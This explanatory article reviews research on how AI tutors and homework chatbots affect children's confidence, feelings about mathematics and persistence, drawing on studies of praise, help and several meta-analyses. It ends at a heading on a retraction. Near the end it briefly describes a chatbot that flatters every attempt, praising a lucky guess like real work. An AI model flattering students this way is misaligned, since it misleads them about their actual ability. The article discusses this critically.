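# How AI tutors affect students' confidence, emotions and persistence

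## What are self-efficacy, achievement emotions and persistence, and how can they be separated from knowledge?

An AI tutor is software that uses AI to teach or to guide practice, either through steps and hints or through conversation. Schools and researchers judge these tutors mainly by whether students who practised with them do better on later tests than students who did not. But learning a subject also changes how students feel about it, how able they believe they are, and how long they keep going when the work gets hard. Psychologists name and measure each of these separately.

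Suppose Ines, who is ten, spends a term practising fractions with an AI tutor. She solves 11 of 20 test problems at the start of the term and 15 of 20 at the end, but her response to the statement "I enjoy my math class" falls from 4 to 2 on a five-point scale. If the tutor caused that fall, it is an affective side effect, meaning a change, good or bad, in a student's confidence, feelings or willingness to continue that a tutor causes alongside its effect on knowledge. But Ines also grew older during the term, fractions are harder than last year's sums, and she might have lost interest in mathematics with a workbook too. The side effect is the difference between how she feels now and how she would have felt without the tutor. Researchers can't observe that difference for a single child, so they estimate it by comparing groups, preferably groups assigned at random.

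Human teachers produce the same pattern often enough to make the case realistic. *Challenges and Tradeoffs of Good Teaching* (Blazar and Pollard, 2023) analysed 53 American fourth- and fifth-grade teachers who had been randomly assigned to classes. Teachers who did more for mathematics scores tended to do less for pupils' engagement and happiness in class, with moderate correlations between −0.24 and −0.43, though some teachers managed both. *Teacher and Teaching Effects on Students' Academic Behaviors and Mindsets* (Blazar and Kraft, 2015) found that teachers affect pupils' confidence in mathematics and happiness in class about as strongly as they affect scores, but that the teachers who raise scores are often not the ones who improve confidence or happiness.

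The answer may depend heavily on the kind of software. A step-based tutoring system, an older type of AI tutor, checks each step of a problem and offers prewritten hints. Ninth-graders used one to practise linear graphs in *Self-Efficacy and Favorability Shape Learning from Tutoring Systems and Paper Practice* (Cen, Aleven and colleagues, 2026). Newer AI tutors guide the student in conversation. A homework assistant is a general chatbot that students use for schoolwork and that will usually give answers on request. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) tested something similar with adults solving fraction problems. They had GPT-5 in a sidebar, with each problem and its solution already in the prompt, so they could get the answer by typing "answer?". Ines could put the same fraction problem to any of these programs and do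 very different amounts of thinking, which is a reason to be wary of applying a finding about one to another.

### Measuring confidence, feelings and persistence

Self-efficacy is a person's belief that they can do a particular task, such as adding two fractions with different denominators. Earlier success at similar tasks is a key source of this belief. Albert Bandura, the psychologist whose work established the concept, recommended asking about specific tasks on a scale from 0 to 100. Cen and colleagues used six items that followed his guidelines, including "Decide what numbers to place along each axis", which students rated from "Cannot do at all" to "Highly certain I can do". Three items covered reading graphs and three covered drawing them, matching the two units the students practised.

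Self-concept is a broader judgement of how good one is at a subject. A typical item is "Mathematics is one of my best subjects". *The Murky Distinction Between Self-Concept and Self-Efficacy* (Marsh, Pekrun and colleagues, 2019) explains how it differs from self-efficacy. Self-efficacy items measure only whether people believe they can do a defined task in the future, whereas self-concept rests largely on past results and includes a judgement of how good those results were. In the paper's example, a runner believes they can run 100 metres in 13 seconds. That belief is self-efficacy. Whether 13 seconds is a good time is a separate judgement, which depends on whom the runner compares themselves with. Students compare themselves with classmates and also compare their own results across subjects. So if every pupil in Ines's class improved at fractions with the same tutor, her self-efficacy could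 rise while her self-concept stayed the same, because her rank in the class had not changed.

A questionnaire's name doesn't reliably show whether it measures self-efficacy or self-concept. Among 3,350 students in 43 German schools, Marsh and colleagues found that "self-efficacy" items asking in general terms about doing well in mathematics were statistically indistinguishable from self-concept. Items about confidence in solving specified problems were distinguishable. The distinction also seems to matter later in life. Parker (2014), in *Juxtaposing math self efficacy and self concept*, followed 10,370 Australians for eight years from age 15. Of the two, only self-efficacy in mathematics predicted who entered university, while only self-concept predicted who went on to study science, technology, engineering or mathematics. These are associations, though Parker controlled for many background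 differences.

Achievement emotions are emotions tied to learning and its results, such as enjoyment, boredom, anxiety and hopelessness. The main tool for measuring them is the Achievement Emotions Questionnaire, which the psychologist Reinhard Pekrun developed with colleagues. The original has 232 items. The revision by Pekrun, Perry and colleagues (2022), *Achievement Emotions Questionnaire*, covers twelve emotions in 79 items, with separate questions about feelings before, during and after work. "I enjoy the challenges in my work" counts towards enjoyment, and "I have lost all hope in understanding my assignments" towards hopelessness. The wording suits university students, but there is an elementary-school version for children of Ines's age. It covers enjoyment, boredom and anxiety about mathematics in class, homework and tests. *Psychometric properties of the Portuguese version of the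 Achievement Emotions Questionnaire*, by Sanches, Monteiro and colleagues, tested it with 350 third- and fourth-graders.

Students' emotions about mathematics are only partly related to their grades. In *Measuring emotions in mathematics*, Bieleke, Goetz and colleagues (2022) gave 781 German students in grades 5 to 10 a questionnaire about these emotions and compared the answers with the students' last reported grade. Enjoyment correlated with grades at 0.46, hopelessness at −0.49 and boredom at only −0.17. Squaring these correlations shows that enjoyment shares about a fifth of its variation with grades, while boredom shares only 3%. A bored student may therefore be doing well, and a teacher who sees only the grades would probably not notice the boredom.

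An attitude towards a subject is a lasting liking or dislike of it, together with the value a student places on it. Bieleke and colleagues measured interest with items like "Engaging in mathematics is one of my favorite activities", and value with "It is very important for me to get a good grade in mathematics". In principle, an attitude outlasts an emotion, but the two are hard to separate in questionnaire data. Interest and enjoyment correlated at 0.91 in the German sample, so a single survey is hardly enough to distinguish them, and showing that a dislike has lasted takes repeated surveys over months. Liking the software is also different from liking the subject, as Ines might be fond of her tutor and still dislike fractions. Cen and colleagues asked directly about liking the software ("I like doing math problems with the computer tutor") and kept the answers separate from confidence in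 mathematics.

Persistence is continuing to work on a task after it becomes difficult. Researchers can ask about it in questionnaires, but behaviour is usually more convincing evidence. Liu and colleagues put a "skip" button beside each problem and told participants that wrong answers carried no penalty, so skipping meant choosing not to try. They treat the skip rate as a measure of motivation independent of ability, but it probably depends partly on ability too. Someone who can't see how to start a three-step fraction problem has less reason to type anything, so a loss of skill could raise the skip rate even if motivation stayed the same.

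### Confidence in mathematics and confidence in using AI

Suppose Ines rates in a survey how sure she is that she can finish her fractions homework. She might answer 90 if she assumes she can use the chatbot and 40 if she assumes she can't. Both answers are honest, but only the second describes her confidence in mathematics.

Many studies of students and AI do not make this distinction clearly. *AI anxiety and AI dependence among undergraduates* used a 22-item "AI self-efficacy" scale that includes the statement that AI products "are helpful for learning". Agreeing with it expresses an opinion of the products, not necessarily a belief about one's own ability. *Perceived AI interactivity and motivated learning behaviors in AI-Supported EFL learning* defines self-efficacy as belief in one's ability to perform learning tasks, but justifies studying it by saying that learners must judge how well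 they can use AI tools. Other studies are more careful. *Problematic reliance on generative AI among university students* uses the term "self-efficacy" on its own for skill with prompts and outputs, but states that this differs from academic self-efficacy. *The relationship between academic self-efficacy and GenAI dependence among college students* asked students whether they could perform satisfactorily "through my own efforts", which largely limits the question to their own ability.

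The two kinds of confidence can even move in opposite directions. *Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing* (2026) predicts that students who outsource most of their writing will report high AI-assisted self-efficacy, while those who hold back and verify will report less. A survey of 319 knowledge workers, summarised in *When Does GenAI Use Support Critical Thinking?* (2026), found that people confident in their ability to do a task without AI reported more critical thinking, while people confident in the AI's ability reported less. Pooling studies of different kinds of self-efficacy makes the problem harder to see. In *A Bayesian meta-analysis of the association between AI literacy and self-efficacy*, Wan, Wen and colleagues (2026) combined 36 studies of 25,251 students and found a correlation of 0.495, but the studies measured AI, academic, creative or entrepreneurial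 self-efficacy, and the strength of the link differed between them. We can learn little from the average about whether students who are good with AI feel more able in any particular subject.

### Effect size and the calibration gap

Studies use different scales, so researchers convert their results to an effect size, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the scores are. For example, if pupils with a tutor average 3.1 on a scale of how much they enjoy mathematics, pupils with a workbook average 3.5, and the standard deviation is 0.8, the effect size is (3.1 − 3.5) / 0.8 = −0.5. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 69% of the workbook group enjoy mathematics more than the average pupil in the tutor group. Researchers write the effect size as *d*, or as *g* when it includes a small correction for sample size.

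Converting a result to *d* can hide a large relative difference. After a practice phase, Liu and colleagues took the AI away and set three more problems. In their first experiment, people who had used the AI solved 57% of these problems and the others solved 74%. With a pooled standard deviation of about 0.38, that gives *d* = −0.45. The AI group skipped 20% of the problems and the others skipped 11%. That gives a *d* of 0.27, which is small by the usual conventions, even though the AI group gave up nearly twice as often.

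Confidence raises a further question, whether it is warranted. The calibration gap compares it with performance on an unaided test, a test taken after the AI has been removed:

calibration gap = expected success − achieved success on the unaided test

A student who expects to solve 80% of the problems and solves 5 out of 10 has a gap of 80 − 50 = +30 percentage points. A positive gap means overconfidence and a negative one underconfidence. The method is an old one in self-efficacy research. As Marsh and colleagues describe it, researchers show students problems, ask how confident they are of solving them, and then set the same or similar problems as a test. A rating of 80 on Bandura's scale shows how certain a student is, which is not quite a forecast of solving 80% of the items, so to calculate a gap in percentage points it is better to ask "How many of these ten will you get right on your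 own?"

The gap doesn't show how high either confidence or performance is. Suppose the same student had expected to solve 40% of the problems before the tutoring and solved 30%. The gap then grew from +10 to +30 even though the student had learned something, because confidence rose by 40 points and performance by 20. The gap is also imprecise when the test has only ten problems. A student who would solve 65% in the long run will get five or fewer right about a quarter of the time, so one student's gap is weak evidence and group averages are more useful. But gaps of +30 and −30 cancel out, so a class can have an average gap of zero even if nobody in it is well calibrated.

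### The total effect and the effect at equal knowledge

When Ines's enjoyment falls, we might want to know both the tutor's total effect on her feelings and its effect at equal knowledge. The total effect is the whole difference the tutor makes, including any pleasure or gloom that comes from knowing more about fractions. The effect at equal knowledge is the difference between how she feels and how she would feel if she had learned exactly as much some other way. A school choosing between products mostly needs the total effect, but a designer who wants to know whether the way the tutor teaches is putting children off also needs the effect at equal knowledge.

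In the simplest case the two are related by addition:

total effect = effect at equal knowledge + (gain in score × change in enjoyment per point of score)

Suppose a tutor raises test scores by 20 points, each point raises enjoyment by 0.2 on a 100-point scale, and the dullness of the exercises lowers enjoyment by 10. The total effect on enjoyment is −10 + (20 × 0.2) = −6. If the dullness lowered enjoyment by only 4, the total effect would be zero. A trial's finding of "no effect on enjoyment" would then be correct, but it wouldn't show that students' success had offset the dullness.

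A randomised trial estimates the total effect directly, by comparing everyone who got the tutor with everyone who did not. The effect at equal knowledge is much harder to estimate. Comparing only students who ended with the same score can give a badly misleading result. In the invented trial below, half of each group likes mathematics from the start and half does not. The tutor adds 20 points to the score of every student who uses it and has no effect on enjoyment.

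| Pupils | Final score | Enjoyment (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Keen, with tutor | 90 | 80 |
| Reluctant, with tutor | 70 | 40 |
| Keen, with workbook | 70 | 80 |
| Reluctant, with workbook | 50 | 40 |

Average enjoyment is 60 in both groups, so the total effect is correctly zero. Among pupils who scored 70, however, enjoyment is 40 with the tutor and 80 with the workbook, so the tutor appears to have halved enjoyment. This difference arises because the tutor raised reluctant pupils to a score that only keen pupils reach without it. Random assignment made the two groups alike at the start, but selecting pupils by a score that the tutor had changed removed that similarity.

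Liu and colleagues point out that something similar happened in their first experiment. They excluded people who failed an attention check or solved fewer than 3 of the 12 practice problems. The AI group could use AI on those problems, so people who could not do fractions could still pass. The exclusions removed 6 of 191 people from the AI group and 43 of 163 from the other group, which probably left more weak solvers in the AI group. In the second experiment, the researchers selected people using a pretest that everyone took without AI. The exclusion rates were 12% and 13%, and the difference in unaided performance shrank from 17 percentage points to 6. Other details also changed, so selection may not explain the whole decrease.

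There are better ways to compare students with roughly equal knowledge. Researchers can measure liking and skill before the tutoring starts and compare keen pupils in one group with keen pupils in the other, although their final scores in the table above still differ by 20 points. They can let both groups practise until they reach the same standard, but then practice time is unequal. Or they can estimate the terms of the equation above statistically, which is called mediation analysis. Cen and colleagues ran a check of this type because their students had rated the tutor and the paper exercises after the test, when their results might have affected the ratings. They found no significant link between test scores and ratings (*p* = 0.10), but with 54 students they could easily have missed a modest one. Mediation analysis also assumes that nothing unmeasured affects both the score and the feeling.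 A parent who helps with fractions and makes them fun would break that assumption. Assigning the tutor at random does not solve this problem, because students' scores are still not assigned at random.

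## By what routes could a tutor change a student's confidence and feelings?

If a tutor changes how Ines feels about fractions by more than her new knowledge can explain, the way it teaches must be part of the cause. Psychologists have studied several possible causes, mostly with human teachers, parents and therapists. In each case, the tutor does something, the student draws a conclusion from it, and that conclusion changes their confidence or feelings. The student's conclusion is the step most likely to differ with software, since a child may take a teacher's hint as a judgement and a program's hint as routine.

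### Four sources of confidence

In *Self-efficacy*, Bandura (1977) argues that people judge what they can do from four kinds of information: their own successes and failures, watching others, being told that they can do it, and bodily signs such as tension. Education researchers have adopted the same four, as Hendricks (2016) describes in *The Sources of Self-Efficacy*. Bandura's own evidence came from treating phobias, so applying the theory to a student learning fractions, and then to software that tutors the student, takes two separate inferences.

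Bandura thought a person's own successes were the most influential source of confidence. An AI tutor can provide many by matching problems to the student, but they should not all count equally, because people learn nothing new about themselves from succeeding at an easy task. Failures do the most damage early on, before confidence has built up. People who have setbacks but notice that they are improving gain more confidence than people who succeed but have stopped improving. A tutor that keeps Ines at 95% correct with easy sums might therefore raise her confidence less than one that takes her from 60% to 75% on hard ones.

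Watching someone else builds confidence best when that person resembles the learner and visibly struggles. Bandura reported that phobic patients benefited more from seeing people overcome their difficulties through effort than from seeing experts perform with ease. A chatbot that produces a flawless solution in two seconds neither resembles Ines nor visibly struggles, so it may teach her the method without giving her any reason to think she could have found it.

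Encouragement is easy to build into software, but Bandura considered it a weak source of confidence by itself, because later failures readily undo it. It works better alongside practical help. People who are told they can succeed and also get help tend to try harder than people who only get help. A child may also give less weight to "you can do this" from a program than from a teacher who has watched her work for a year.

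People who feel physically tense expect to do badly. Making a mistake in front of a program might be less stressful than in front of a class, and a calmer student might feel more capable. However, Bandura doubted that the effect of reassurance alone would last. When experimenters gave phobic patients false readings suggesting that they were calm, the patients' behaviour changed little or not at all.

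### Who gets the credit

A tutor could change a student's confidence by affecting her attributions, the explanations she gives for her successes and failures. In Bandura's account, success builds more self-efficacy when people attribute it to their own skill than when they attribute it to special outside help, and the more extensive the help, the more credit people are likely to give it. If an AI tutor supplies the first step of every fractions problem, a student may reasonably conclude that she can do fractions with the tutor, and become no more confident of doing them alone. She could also wrongly take credit for the tutor's work.

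Bandura argued against leaving students to struggle alone. In the phobia treatment he favoured, therapists first gave patients as much help as they needed to do what they feared, then withdrew it, and then arranged for them to succeed independently in varied situations. A tutor could do the same by giving fewer hints as the student improves and ending each session with a few problems without hints. Two tutors that give the same number of hints might therefore affect confidence quite differently if only one of them lets students find out what they can do without help.

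Bandura also argued that success with little effort suggests high ability, while the same success after a long struggle suggests less. If a tutor makes Ines work for every answer, she may credit herself with the success and still think she is slow.

### Help and praise as signs of low ability

Children treat help as evidence of how able the person receiving it is. In *The Down Side of Help* (1990), Graham and Barker showed children films of pupils working, in which one pupil received help without asking and another received none. Children as young as five judged the helped pupil to be less clever. *The Unintended Negative Consequences of Help in Childhood* (Sierksma and Shutts, 2025) reviews this experiment and later ones, including evidence that help can affect how recipients see themselves. In one study, girls aged 6 to 11 reported feeling less smart after an experimenter gave them help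 they hadn't asked for on a paper-folding task.

The kind of help matters too. After watching videos of people getting help, children aged 7 to 12 thought those who received answers were less smart, and would learn less, than those who received hints or questions. In another experiment, an adult either finished a puzzle for 4- and 5-year-olds or taught them how to do it. The children then tried to open a wooden box, not knowing that it was impossible. Those whose puzzle the adult had finished gave up sooner. The experiment compared two kinds of help, so it supports teaching over taking over, but it doesn't show that help in general reduces persistence.

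Software removes some of these signals. Sierksma and Shutts point out that learning apps can help a child without classmates seeing it, which should prevent the public judgement that Graham and Barker observed. The child could still judge themselves privately. Help may feel more threatening when it is unrequested or comes from someone of higher status, and a child may or may not see a program as having higher status. An adaptive tutor can also give the most direct help to the weakest students. Many step-based tutoring systems end a series of hints with the answer, so students who can't use the hints see the most answers. Similarly, children helping classmates with quizzes give more answers to those who did badly and more hints to those who did well.

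Praise can carry the same message. The psychologist Wulf-Uwe Meyer and colleagues devised a scenario in which two students do equally well on an easy test and equally badly on a hard one. The teacher praises only one of them for the success and blames only the other for the failure. *The Paradoxical Effect of Praise and Blame* (Kaspar and Stelz, 2013) cites an analysis of several studies in which, on average, 64% of participants concluded that the teacher thought the blamed student was more able.

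One explanation for why praise can make a student seem less able is that people see effort and ability as substitutes. If two students get the same result and the teacher praises one for trying hard, people infer that this student needed to try harder and so is less able. Another is that praise suggests the teacher expected less of the student. Both may be right. Among 79 pupils in *Conceptions of ability and the interpretation of praise, blame, and material rewards*, those who understood the trade-off between effort and ability rated praised children as less able, but other pupils often did so too, because they assumed the praised child usually did worse. Children under about nine do not show Meyer's effect, although younger children already read help as a sign of low ability.

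In *You did incredibly well!*, Schoneveld and Brummelman (2023) gave 63 Dutch children aged 10 to 13 short stories about two pupils who each got 7 out of 10 questions right. When the teacher told one "You did well!" and said nothing to the other, 76% of the children thought the praised pupil was less smart. When one pupil heard "You did INCREDIBLY well!" and the other "You did well!", 79% thought the first was less smart. The researchers registered these predictions before collecting the data. But the children were judging fictional pupils and had to choose one as smarter, so these percentages probably overstate how often children think this way unprompted.

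Kaspar and Stelz describe a twelve-lesson classroom study of praise. Students whose teachers did not praise their answers to memory questions came to rate their own memory more highly, unlike students who received praise for the same answers.

Meyer's effect depends on conditions that a chatbot may not meet. The person giving praise must know the student's ability and must be comparing students with one another. A homework assistant that opens every reply with a compliment treats everyone alike and may have no information about the student's ability, so students have little reason to take the compliment as a sign of either low expectations or ability. An AI tutor that keeps a record of each student's work is more likely to meet these conditions, especially if classmates compare what it tells them.

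### What the praise is for

Mueller and Dweck (1998), in *Praise for Intelligence Can Undermine Children's Motivation and Performance*, studied what happens when praised children later fail. In their first experiment, 128 American fifth-graders did a set of pattern puzzles and heard that they had done very well, whatever their score. Some also heard "You must be smart at these problems", others heard "You must have worked hard at these problems", and the rest heard no explanation. The children then said what kind of problems they would like to do later. Next they did a much harder set, were all told they had done "a lot worse", and then did a set as easy as the first.

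| | Praised for intelligence | Praised for effort | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred problems that would make them look good over ones they would learn from | 67% | 8% | about half |
| After failing: wish to take the problems home (1–6) | 3.25 | 4.53 | 4.30 |
| After failing: enjoyment (1–6) | 4.11 | 4.89 | 4.52 |
| Change in score from first to last set (out of 10) | −0.92 | +1.21 | +0.13 |

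Mueller and Dweck's explanation is that children who hear that success shows intelligence take failure to show a lack of it. Those praised for intelligence did blame their failure more on low ability and less on low effort. In a second experiment, 51 children rated the puzzles before they had failed at anything, and the type of praise made no significant difference to how much they enjoyed the puzzles or wanted to continue. If that is right, a tutor's praise could look harmless while the student keeps succeeding. However, Mueller and Dweck measured persistence by how much children said they wanted to take the problems home, not by whether they kept working.

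A single sentence of praise also had a remarkably large effect, with a gap in score change of about 1.3 standard deviations between the two praised groups. In *Does mindset affect children's ability, school achievement, or response to challenge?*, Li and Bates closely repeated the experiment with 190 children in Harbin, China. They found a score difference of about 0.24 standard deviations in the predicted direction (*p* = 0.064), and no significant differences in enjoyment or the wish to take problems home. The published version, *You can't change your basic ability, but you work at things* (2019), gives *p* = 0.049 for the score difference. After testing 624 children in three studies, Li and Bates concluded that praise for intelligence did not harm performance.

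In an American experiment, *Effects of Praise and "Easy" Feedback on Children's Persistence and Self-Evaluations*, Bennett-Pierre, Chernuta and colleagues gave shape puzzles to 150 children aged 7 and 8 over video calls. In the preregistered comparison, children praised for being good at puzzles and children praised for working hard did not differ in persistence or self-evaluation after failing. In an unplanned comparison, children praised for hard work persisted more than children who were told only that they had finished (*d* = 0.61). With 30 children in each group, the study could reliably detect only large effects. Praise for effort may well be the better choice, but these replications give designers little reason to expect benefits as large as those reported in 1998.

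### How strong the praise is

Adults often exaggerate praise for the children who seem to need it most. In *That's not Just Beautiful—That's Incredibly Beautiful!*, Brummelman, Thomaes and colleagues (2014) asked 712 adults to write praise for imaginary children. The adults inflated 33% of their praise for children with low self-esteem, using words like "incredibly" or "perfect", compared with 18% for children with high self-esteem. Among 114 parents giving their child arithmetic problems at home, those whose child had lower self-esteem also gave more inflated praise.

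The team then tested the effects on 240 children aged 8 to 12 in a Dutch science museum. Each child copied a Van Gogh painting and received a note, supposedly from a professional painter, that called the drawing "beautiful" or "incredibly beautiful", or did not comment on it. The children then chose what to draw next from four pairs of figures, each with an easy option and a hard one that would teach them more. Compared with ordinary praise, inflated praise led children with low self-esteem to choose fewer hard figures and children with high self-esteem to choose more. The harmful effect was statistically clear only for children more than 1.3 standard deviations below the average in self-esteem, about one child in ten if scores follow a bell curve.

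Brummelman and colleagues suggest that this happens because "incredibly" sets a standard that less confident children fear they can't meet again. Meyer's effect doesn't seem to explain it, because children who received inflated praise did not think that the painter considered them untalented, and they found the note as sincere as ordinary praise. There was also no equally good classmate whose plainer note they could compare with their own.

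A later experiment supports part of this account. In *Parental praise and children's exploration*, Brummelman, Grapsas and van der Kooij (2022) had 202 children copy lines in virtual reality while a parent watched. Halfway through, the parent gave modest praise ("You did well!"), inflated praise ("You did *incredibly* well!") or no praise. Compared with no praise, modest praise led children with lower self-esteem to vary their movements more after a failure, as if searching for a better method, but inflated praise did not. Modest praise had the opposite effect on children with higher self-esteem. The effects were small. A tutor that encourages every student in the same way could therefore help some and discourage others, with an average effect near zero.

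### Control, value and emotion

Confidence also affects feelings. In Reinhard Pekrun's 2006 control-value theory, achievement emotions depend on how much control students feel they have over a task and its result, and how much they value them. Students enjoy work that they feel able to do and care about. They are anxious when failure matters and they aren't sure they can avoid it, and hopeless when they are sure they can't. Work that seems pointless bores them, whether it is too hard or too easy. In the theory, people also feel pride when they credit a success to themselves and gratitude when they credit it to someone else.

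Each of the routes above could change a student's sense of control and therefore these emotions. An AI tutor might also change how much a student values learning the material. If a chatbot can divide fractions instantly, Ines may wonder why she needs to learn how. An assistant that gives answers could then make her less anxious about homework, because it gets done, but more bored with mathematics. A survey that measured only anxiety would show an improvement and miss the boredom.

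Much of the evidence for the theory comes from correlations among students in ordinary classes. The theory fits the German survey, in which hopelessness was much more closely related to mathematics grades than boredom was, since grades probably reflect control more than value. But correlations can't show that changing a student's sense of control would change the student's emotions.

### Why discomfort is not always harm

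Some discomfort is part of learning, though a tutor could make students more comfortable by removing every difficulty. Sidney D'Mello and Arthur Graesser proposed a model of how emotions change during difficult work. In their model, an engaged student becomes confused when something doesn't fit. Working it out restores engagement, but if the student can't, confusion turns into frustration and eventually boredom.

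*Dynamics of Affective States During Complex Learning* (2012) tested the model with students using AutoTutor, an older conversational tutor. After sessions of about half an hour, the students watched recordings of themselves and labelled their feelings at around 110 points. The order of these feelings broadly matched the model. But Karumbaiah, Baker and colleagues (2021) later showed that several studies of this kind had miscalculated how often one emotion would follow another by chance. When they reanalysed ten datasets correctly, the results did not match the model.

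Some experimental evidence suggests that confusion can help students learn. In *Confusion Can Be Beneficial for Learning* (2014), D'Mello, Lehman and colleagues had two computer characters contradict each other about scientific studies and asked learners who was right. Learners who were confused by the contradictions did substantially better on later tests, but the contradictions had no effect on those who were not confused. The researchers randomised the contradictions but could not randomise who became confused, and more attentive learners may have been more likely both to notice a contradiction and to learn.

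Boredom looks more worrying than frustration. *Better to Be Frustrated than Bored* (Baker, D'Mello and colleagues, 2010) combined data from 28 American undergraduates using AutoTutor, 36 Filipino teenagers playing a puzzle game and 140 Filipino teenagers using a step-based algebra tutor. Confusion and concentration were the most common states in all three groups. Boredom lasted longest and was associated with poorer learning and with "gaming the system", such as clicking through hints until the answer appears. Frustration passed more quickly and did not seem to lead to gaming. The data were observational, so boredom may partly be a symptom of having already given up. Still, the findings suggest that a few minutes of frustration on a hard problem is weak evidence of harm, and that designers should worry more about prolonged boredom.

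### One problem and three tutors

Suppose Ines is told that two thirds of a ribbon is three quarters of a metre long and is asked for the length of the whole ribbon. She multiplies the fractions and answers half a metre, which is impossible because the whole ribbon would be shorter than part of it. The correct answer is nine eighths of a metre. The predictions below about help and praise rest on experiments in which a person, real or fictional, gave the help or praise. None of those experiments shows that children react to software in the same way.

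One tutor shows a student the answer with full working. Her confusion ends immediately, and control-value theory predicts that she will feel relief or gratitude but little pride. She has good reason to credit the tutor, so her confidence in solving such problems alone should barely change. Since she didn't ask for the answer, she might also think the tutor didn't expect her to manage. If this happens every day, five minutes may start to seem an unreasonably long time to spend on a problem.

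Another tutor asks Ines whether a ribbon can be shorter than a piece of it. She stays confused for longer than she would with the first tutor. If she then works out that one third of the ribbon is three eighths of a metre, so the whole is nine eighths, most of the credit is hers, and the routes predict pride and greater confidence. If three more hints don't help, they predict frustration, a weaker sense of control and perhaps boredom, and she may end the session feeling worse than she would have with the first tutor. The average effect of hints on feelings should therefore depend on how many students the hints help to reach the answer.

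The last tutor gives the same hint and adds praise when she succeeds. "You're a natural at fractions!" might please her today but make her next failure more discouraging, although the replications leave that in doubt. "Incredible work!" might lead her to choose an easier problem next if her self-esteem is low. "Comparing your answer with the piece showed you the mistake" is safer. It comes closest to the praise that *The effects of praise on children's intrinsic motivation* (2002), a review of earlier research, found most beneficial, because it credits something she can control and sets a standard she can meet again. Such praise helps her only if it is true, and a chatbot that flatters every attempt would praise her the same way for a lucky guess.

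## What do the pooled studies say, and how far can they be trusted?

Unlike the experiments on help and praise, many experiments since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 have tested AI itself. Several meta-analyses have combined their results on motivation and self-efficacy.

A meta-analysis converts each study's result to an effect size, then averages these, giving more weight to more precise studies. Results always vary by chance because each study tests a limited number of students. Heterogeneity is the variation that chance can't explain, and a statistic called I² estimates its share of the total variation. The studies could all be measuring the same effect if I² is 0%, but at 90% they are almost certainly measuring different ones, and the average may not describe any of them well.

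*Effects of generative artificial intelligence on students' learning motivation* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) combined 42 controlled studies of 6,059 students, from primary school to university. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education* (Fan, Ke and colleagues, 2026) covered only universities and grouped motivation, self-efficacy and attitudes as "dispositions". Three other analyses reported on self-efficacy separately. Ren et al. pooled studies of all kinds of AI, while *Does ChatGPT enhance student learning?* (Deng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed experiments with ChatGPT. The third, *Are We Overestimating the Power of Generative AI?*, was a paper at the 2026 meeting of the American Educational Research Association. The last row of the table shows *The effect of ChatGPT on students' learning performance, learning perception, and higher-order thinking*,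 a 2025 meta-analysis by Jin Wang and Wenxiang Fan that its journal has since retracted.

| Meta-analysis | Studies | AI covered | Outcome | Average effect (*g*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | 42 | Generative AI | Motivation | 0.764 |
| Fan and colleagues | 36 | Generative AI | Dispositions | 0.452 |
| Ren et al. | 23 | Any AI, since 2005 | Self-efficacy | 0.758 |
| Deng and colleagues | 69 (62 pooled) | ChatGPT | Self-efficacy | Not significant |
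| *Are We Overestimating the Power of Generative AI?* | 56 | Generative AI | Self-efficacy | Not significant |
| Wang and Fan (retracted) | 51 | ChatGPT | Learning perception | 0.456 |

The study counts are for each whole analysis, and usually only some of the studies measured the outcome in the table.

By the usual conventions these are medium to large effects, but I² for motivation was 93.7%, meaning that sampling error explains little of the variation between studies. Fang and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 0.566 to 0.962 for the average effect. Their prediction interval, the range in which the effect in a new setting would probably fall, runs from −0.689 to 2.217. Taken at face value, these figures imply that AI would lower motivation in about one setting in seven.

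High heterogeneity also reduces the influence of large studies. The standard method assumes that each study measures its own true effect, so a large study gives a precise estimate only for its own setting. With as much variation as Fang and colleagues found, a study of 400 students gets only about a sixth more weight than a study of 40. This matters because small studies are less reliable than large ones.

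### Why the analyses disagree about self-efficacy

The disagreement may come partly from the tools. Ren et al. accepted studies published from January 2005 to February 2025, so their 23 studies could include step-based tutoring systems as well as chatbots. Step-based systems leave more of the work to students, who may therefore take more credit for their successes than they would with ChatGPT. Ren et al. found that the effect on self-efficacy varied with the AI's role and with the subject. Differences in subject may also contribute to the disagreement, since Deng and colleagues drew mainly on universities and heavily on language courses.

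The two analyses that found no significant effect on self-efficacy both found improvements in motivation. We would expect this if students enjoyed working with a chatbot without feeling more capable as a result. But the two analyses probably share many studies, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmation of each other.

Control groups also differ. Deng and colleagues required a comparison group without ChatGPT, but that group might have had a teacher's feedback, a search engine or no help at all. *Color Me Confounded* (Lawson, Martella and colleagues, 2026) checked whether the groups in these studies had the same teaching methods, practice and time. Many did not, and many papers described the teaching too vaguely to tell. If only the ChatGPT group gets feedback, any gain in confidence might come from the feedback rather than from AI. In some studies students could use ChatGPT during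 the final test, so it is hard to know whether those who agreed with "I can do this" meant with or without ChatGPT.

A nonsignificant result also doesn't mean there is no effect. For a category that includes students' sense of belonging, Fan and colleagues found an average of 1.328, larger than any in the table, but it was not significant because it rested on three effect sizes and the confidence interval ran from −0.017 to 2.673. A modest benefit for self-efficacy could have gone undetected in the same way. The difference in tools seems the most promising explanation, and a simple first test would be to separate Ren et al.'s studies of chatbots from those of older tutors.

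### Mostly university students, mostly languages

The 42 studies of motivation gave 56 effect sizes, because some contributed more than one result. Of these effect sizes, 43 came from universities, nine from secondary schools and four from primary schools. Language learning accounted for 32 and mathematics for four. An average for primary-school mathematics would therefore be based on at most four results, and possibly none.

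The effects were smaller for younger students, averaging 0.311 in primary schools, 0.360 in secondary schools and 0.886 in universities. The average for mathematics was 0.711, but it came from few results, so the confidence interval was wide, from 0.356 to 1.066. The average for science was 0.109, from three results. Fang and colleagues treat these comparisons as exploratory because nobody assigned students to a subject or an age group. The university results may differ from the school results because, for example, more of the university studies involved language teaching, or because they used different questionnaires.

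AI tutors probably work better for languages than for many other subjects. Chatting with an AI in English is itself practice, and students may be less embarrassed by mistakes than in front of a class. In mathematics, by contrast, a student who asks an AI to divide two fractions may get the answer without doing any of the work. Children may also respond differently from adults who chose their course and can judge when to ask for help. Stanford SCALE's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, a March 2026 review of research relevant to schools, describes the evidence on how AI affects schoolchildren as "still extremely limited".

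### The retraction of Wang and Fan

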